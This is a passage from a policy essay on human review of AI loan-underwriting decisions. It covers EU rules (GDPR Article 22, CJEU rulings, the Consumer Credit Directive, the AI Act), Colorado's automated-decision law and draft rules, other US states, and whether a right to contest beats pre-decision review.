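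The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes from this study that human oversight alone doesn't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That seems right, because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether reviewers catch errors such as a misread bank statement, which they can check against the document.

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) included a lending task in which people recruited online made predictions about borrowers with the help of a risk score. Participants couldn't judge the score's accuracy well and didn't rely on it more when it performed better, no matter how the researchers presented it. Experienced underwriters might do better than these laypeople.

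Evidence from real decisions comes mostly from courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. If underwriters vary as much, the choice of reviewer matters more than having a review at all. A lender could measure its reviewers to find the good ones, but it would need to approve some loans on each reviewer's judgment and wait to see who repaid.

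HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from its work on credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The photographer's file is ambiguous because both income figures are defensible. An underwriter could phone her and ask about her expenses, but a reviewer with 11 minutes probably won't.

Lenders and supervisors often check how frequently reviewers overrule a system, but this rate can mislead because it counts correct and mistaken reversals alike. Suppose 4,000 of the lender's 80,000 refusals are wrong, and its reviewers reverse half of those along with 3% of the 76,000 correct refusals. More than half of their 4,280 reversals (2,280) would be mistakes, even though the overall rate of 5.4% might suggest that they were exercising sound, independent judgment. A rate near zero is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agent is rarely wrong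 or that nobody is reading the files.

A better check is to slip files with known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show it fails to prevent harm. US law does not apply this standard to lenders that advertise a human in the loop.

### The European answer

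Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

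The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have an employee sign off on each refusal, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. *Human Oversight* (2025), a TechDispatch from the European Data Protection Supervisor, examines common assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it.

The Court of Justice made the manoeuvre harder in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation of the score,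 since the bureau would have no duty to provide one and the bank would be unable to.

The ruling concerned a score from a separate company, but its reasoning could also apply to an agent that writes a memo for an underwriter. If the underwriter follows nearly every recommendation to decline, the memo is arguably the decision, no matter who signs the letter. A lender would then have to show that its underwriters weigh the evidence themselves.

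In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

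A scoring model can meet this standard fairly easily. A lender that uses an agent would have to test it by changing one fact and counting how often the outcome changes. A good answer for the photographer would be that she would have come within the cap with a profit of $47,250 instead of $41,000. That is much more useful than "debt-to-income ratio", which is all that Regulation B requires.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further for ordinary loans. Its rules have applied through national legislation since November 20, 2026, and generally cover consumer credit of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If an assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because the word is "involves"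 and not "solely", a lender can't avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on the decision. A lender that turns someone down after automated processing must also tell her about this right.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The lender will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep logs for at least six months, and assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The system's design must let overseers understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and must help them stay aware that people tend to over-rely on it. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, European applicants can demand that a person intervene, but the AI Act doesn't require that person to have any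 training.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions in May 2024. Legislators later delayed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. On May 14, 2026, before the law could take effect, the governor signed a replacement that starts on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

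Colorado's 2024 law required lenders to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' impact every year. Its replacement drops both duties and focuses on what customers can find out and ask for. Banks and credit unions could count as complying with the 2024 law if they were subject to equivalent supervision, but Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* confirms that the new law covers them like any other lender. The new law also doesn't exempt companies covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. A national bank might still argue in court that federal banking law overrides parts of the Colorado law.

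Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a lender to disclose in advance that it uses automated technology to influence credit decisions. If the result goes against an applicant, the lender has 30 days to describe the technology's role and explain her rights. She can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the sources of her data. She can also correct factual errors and have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

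Under the statute, a lender's ECOA notice satisfies these disclosure duties only if it also contains what Colorado requires, so meeting Regulation B alone is not enough. Cooley slightly overstates the rule by writing that an ECOA notice satisfies the duties, without mentioning this condition.

The right to correct data wouldn't help the photographer, since the profit on her tax return is accurate. Her complaint is that the agent should have used a different figure, so she would need the human review. For that review to be "meaningful" under the statute, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, know the main factors behind the system's output, and not "default" to that output. It would be hard to prove that a reviewer who agreed with the agent had defaulted to it.

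Colorado's attorney general has until January 1 to adopt detailed rules, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) set out a first version in August. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't report to the person who did. Automated decision-making technology could not assist with the review, so a lender couldn't hand it to a second agent. The applicant would get an answer within 45 days, with reasons specific to her evidence.

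A review could still be cursory under the draft. In one of its examples, a shopper who was refused a store card asks for a review, and the reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the limit. The Colorado Department of Law says no further review is necessary. That is sensible for a fixed cut-off, but there is no comparable standard for judging whether an agent worked properly, and a lender might claim that its agent did whenever the log showed no errors. The photographer would do better to send new evidence, such as a list of the deductions that hadn't cost her cash, because the draft says a review would then probably have to consider it.

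Cost is unlikely to justify refusing her a review. The August draft requires the lender to prove that a review isn't commercially reasonable, and half an hour of an underwriter's time costs about $30.

The department's revised draft of October 6 would presume that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the system's output and the decision matched it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation and removes the incentive to have people review decisions. He has a point, since a careful underwriter who agrees with a correct recommendation would trigger the presumption. But, as he acknowledges, the lender can rebut it with evidence of independent review. Without the presumption, a lender could escape the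 law by having somebody glance at each file.

The law does not cover a tool that only organises or summarises information for a human reviewer, as long as the tool makes no recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. An agent that works out an applicant's income for an underwriter's memo probably makes such an inference.

Enforcement is the law's weak point for applicants. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so the photographer couldn't sue under it if her lender ignored her request. He would usually first give the company 60 days to fix the problem, and he has said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Banks and other businesses still asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

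Colorado law also goes further than federal law on vendors. In a discrimination case under state law, the court divides fault between the developer and the lender according to how much each contributed. The statute voids contracts that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor that sells an underwriting agent therefore can't leave the whole risk to the lender.

### California, Texas and other states

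California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027 and cover lending. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A lender can avoid the rules by having a reviewer who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, it must generally offer a way to opt out or an appeal to a person.

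Few loan applicants will benefit from California's rules, because the state privacy statute behind them exempts personal information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers, and most of a consumer's loan file is information of that kind. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers data that California's rules exempt.

Texas law bars developers from intentionally designing AI to discriminate against protected groups, according to the Texas Department of Savings and Mortgage Lending's *AI and Blockchain in the Mortgage Industry* (2025). The law doesn't treat a disparate impact alone as proof of intent, and it deems a federally insured bank compliant with the ban if the bank follows banking law. It doesn't give rejected borrowers a right to human review.

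The Mortgage Bankers Association's *State Artificial Intelligence Law and the Real Estate Finance Industry* (2026) lists only the Colorado and Texas statutes as enacted. It warns against a patchwork of state laws, partly because mortgage lenders rely on federal agencies' software. Few states have enacted AI laws so far, so most Americans whom an AI agent turns down for a loan have no right under such a law to have a person review the decision.

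### A right to contest or a reviewer the applicant never meets

The photographer knows things that no reviewer can find in her file. For example, she might know that $6,000 of her business expenses was depreciation on cameras she had already paid for, while a reviewer who never speaks to her would see only a deduction. Adding the $6,000 back would raise her income to $47,000 a year and lower her ratio to 40.2%, close enough to the cap that a slightly smaller loan would pass.

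Giving applicants a right to contest also takes fewer reviewers than checking every refusal. If 3% of the 80,000 people the lender declines each year ask for a review, that is 2,400 files. Two reviewers could spend an hour on each, whereas 27 reviewers checking every refusal would have half an hour for each.

But how useful the right is depends on how well the letter explains the decision. If the letter gives only "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason, the photographer might assume that her debts are too high and give up. The right also doesn't help people who withdrew before the agent reached a decision, or who got a loan at a higher rate than they deserved and never suspected it.

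Most rejected borrowers probably won't ask for a human review. In US health insurance, the research group KFF found that people with HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed about 44% of the denials that were appealed. The people who appealed presumably had better cases than average, but with so many reversals, it seems likely that many other wrong denials stood because nobody appealed them. Appeals may be as rare or rarer in credit, because a rejected borrower can try another lender.

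Applicants who contest a refusal may also be the ones who need the least help. Suppose a lender wrongly turns down 1,000 people in each of two groups and reverses 80% of the refusals that are contested. If 10% of the first group and 4% of the second contest, the lender corrects 80 mistakes in the first group and 32 in the second. If a reviewer checks every refusal, correcting mistakes doesn't depend on applicants' confidence or their English.

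On current evidence, a right to contest looks better for catching mistakes that involve facts only the applicant knows, while human review before the decision is sent looks better for those visible in the file. Nobody seems to have compared the two in lending. A lender could do so by randomly assigning refusals to two groups. In one, a reviewer would check each refusal before the letter went out. In the other, the letter would state the income figure the agent had used and invite the applicant to dispute it.

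Experienced underwriters would then rework a sample of files from both groups, without knowing which group each file came from, and phone applicants where necessary to establish which of the agent's refusals had been wrong. If 5% were wrong, they would need about 2,400 files from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a method that corrects 30% of the mistakes and one that corrects 15%. At an hour per file, this would take one person about three years. The lender should also record who contested, because the average could hide the fact that hardly anyone in one group uses the right to do so.
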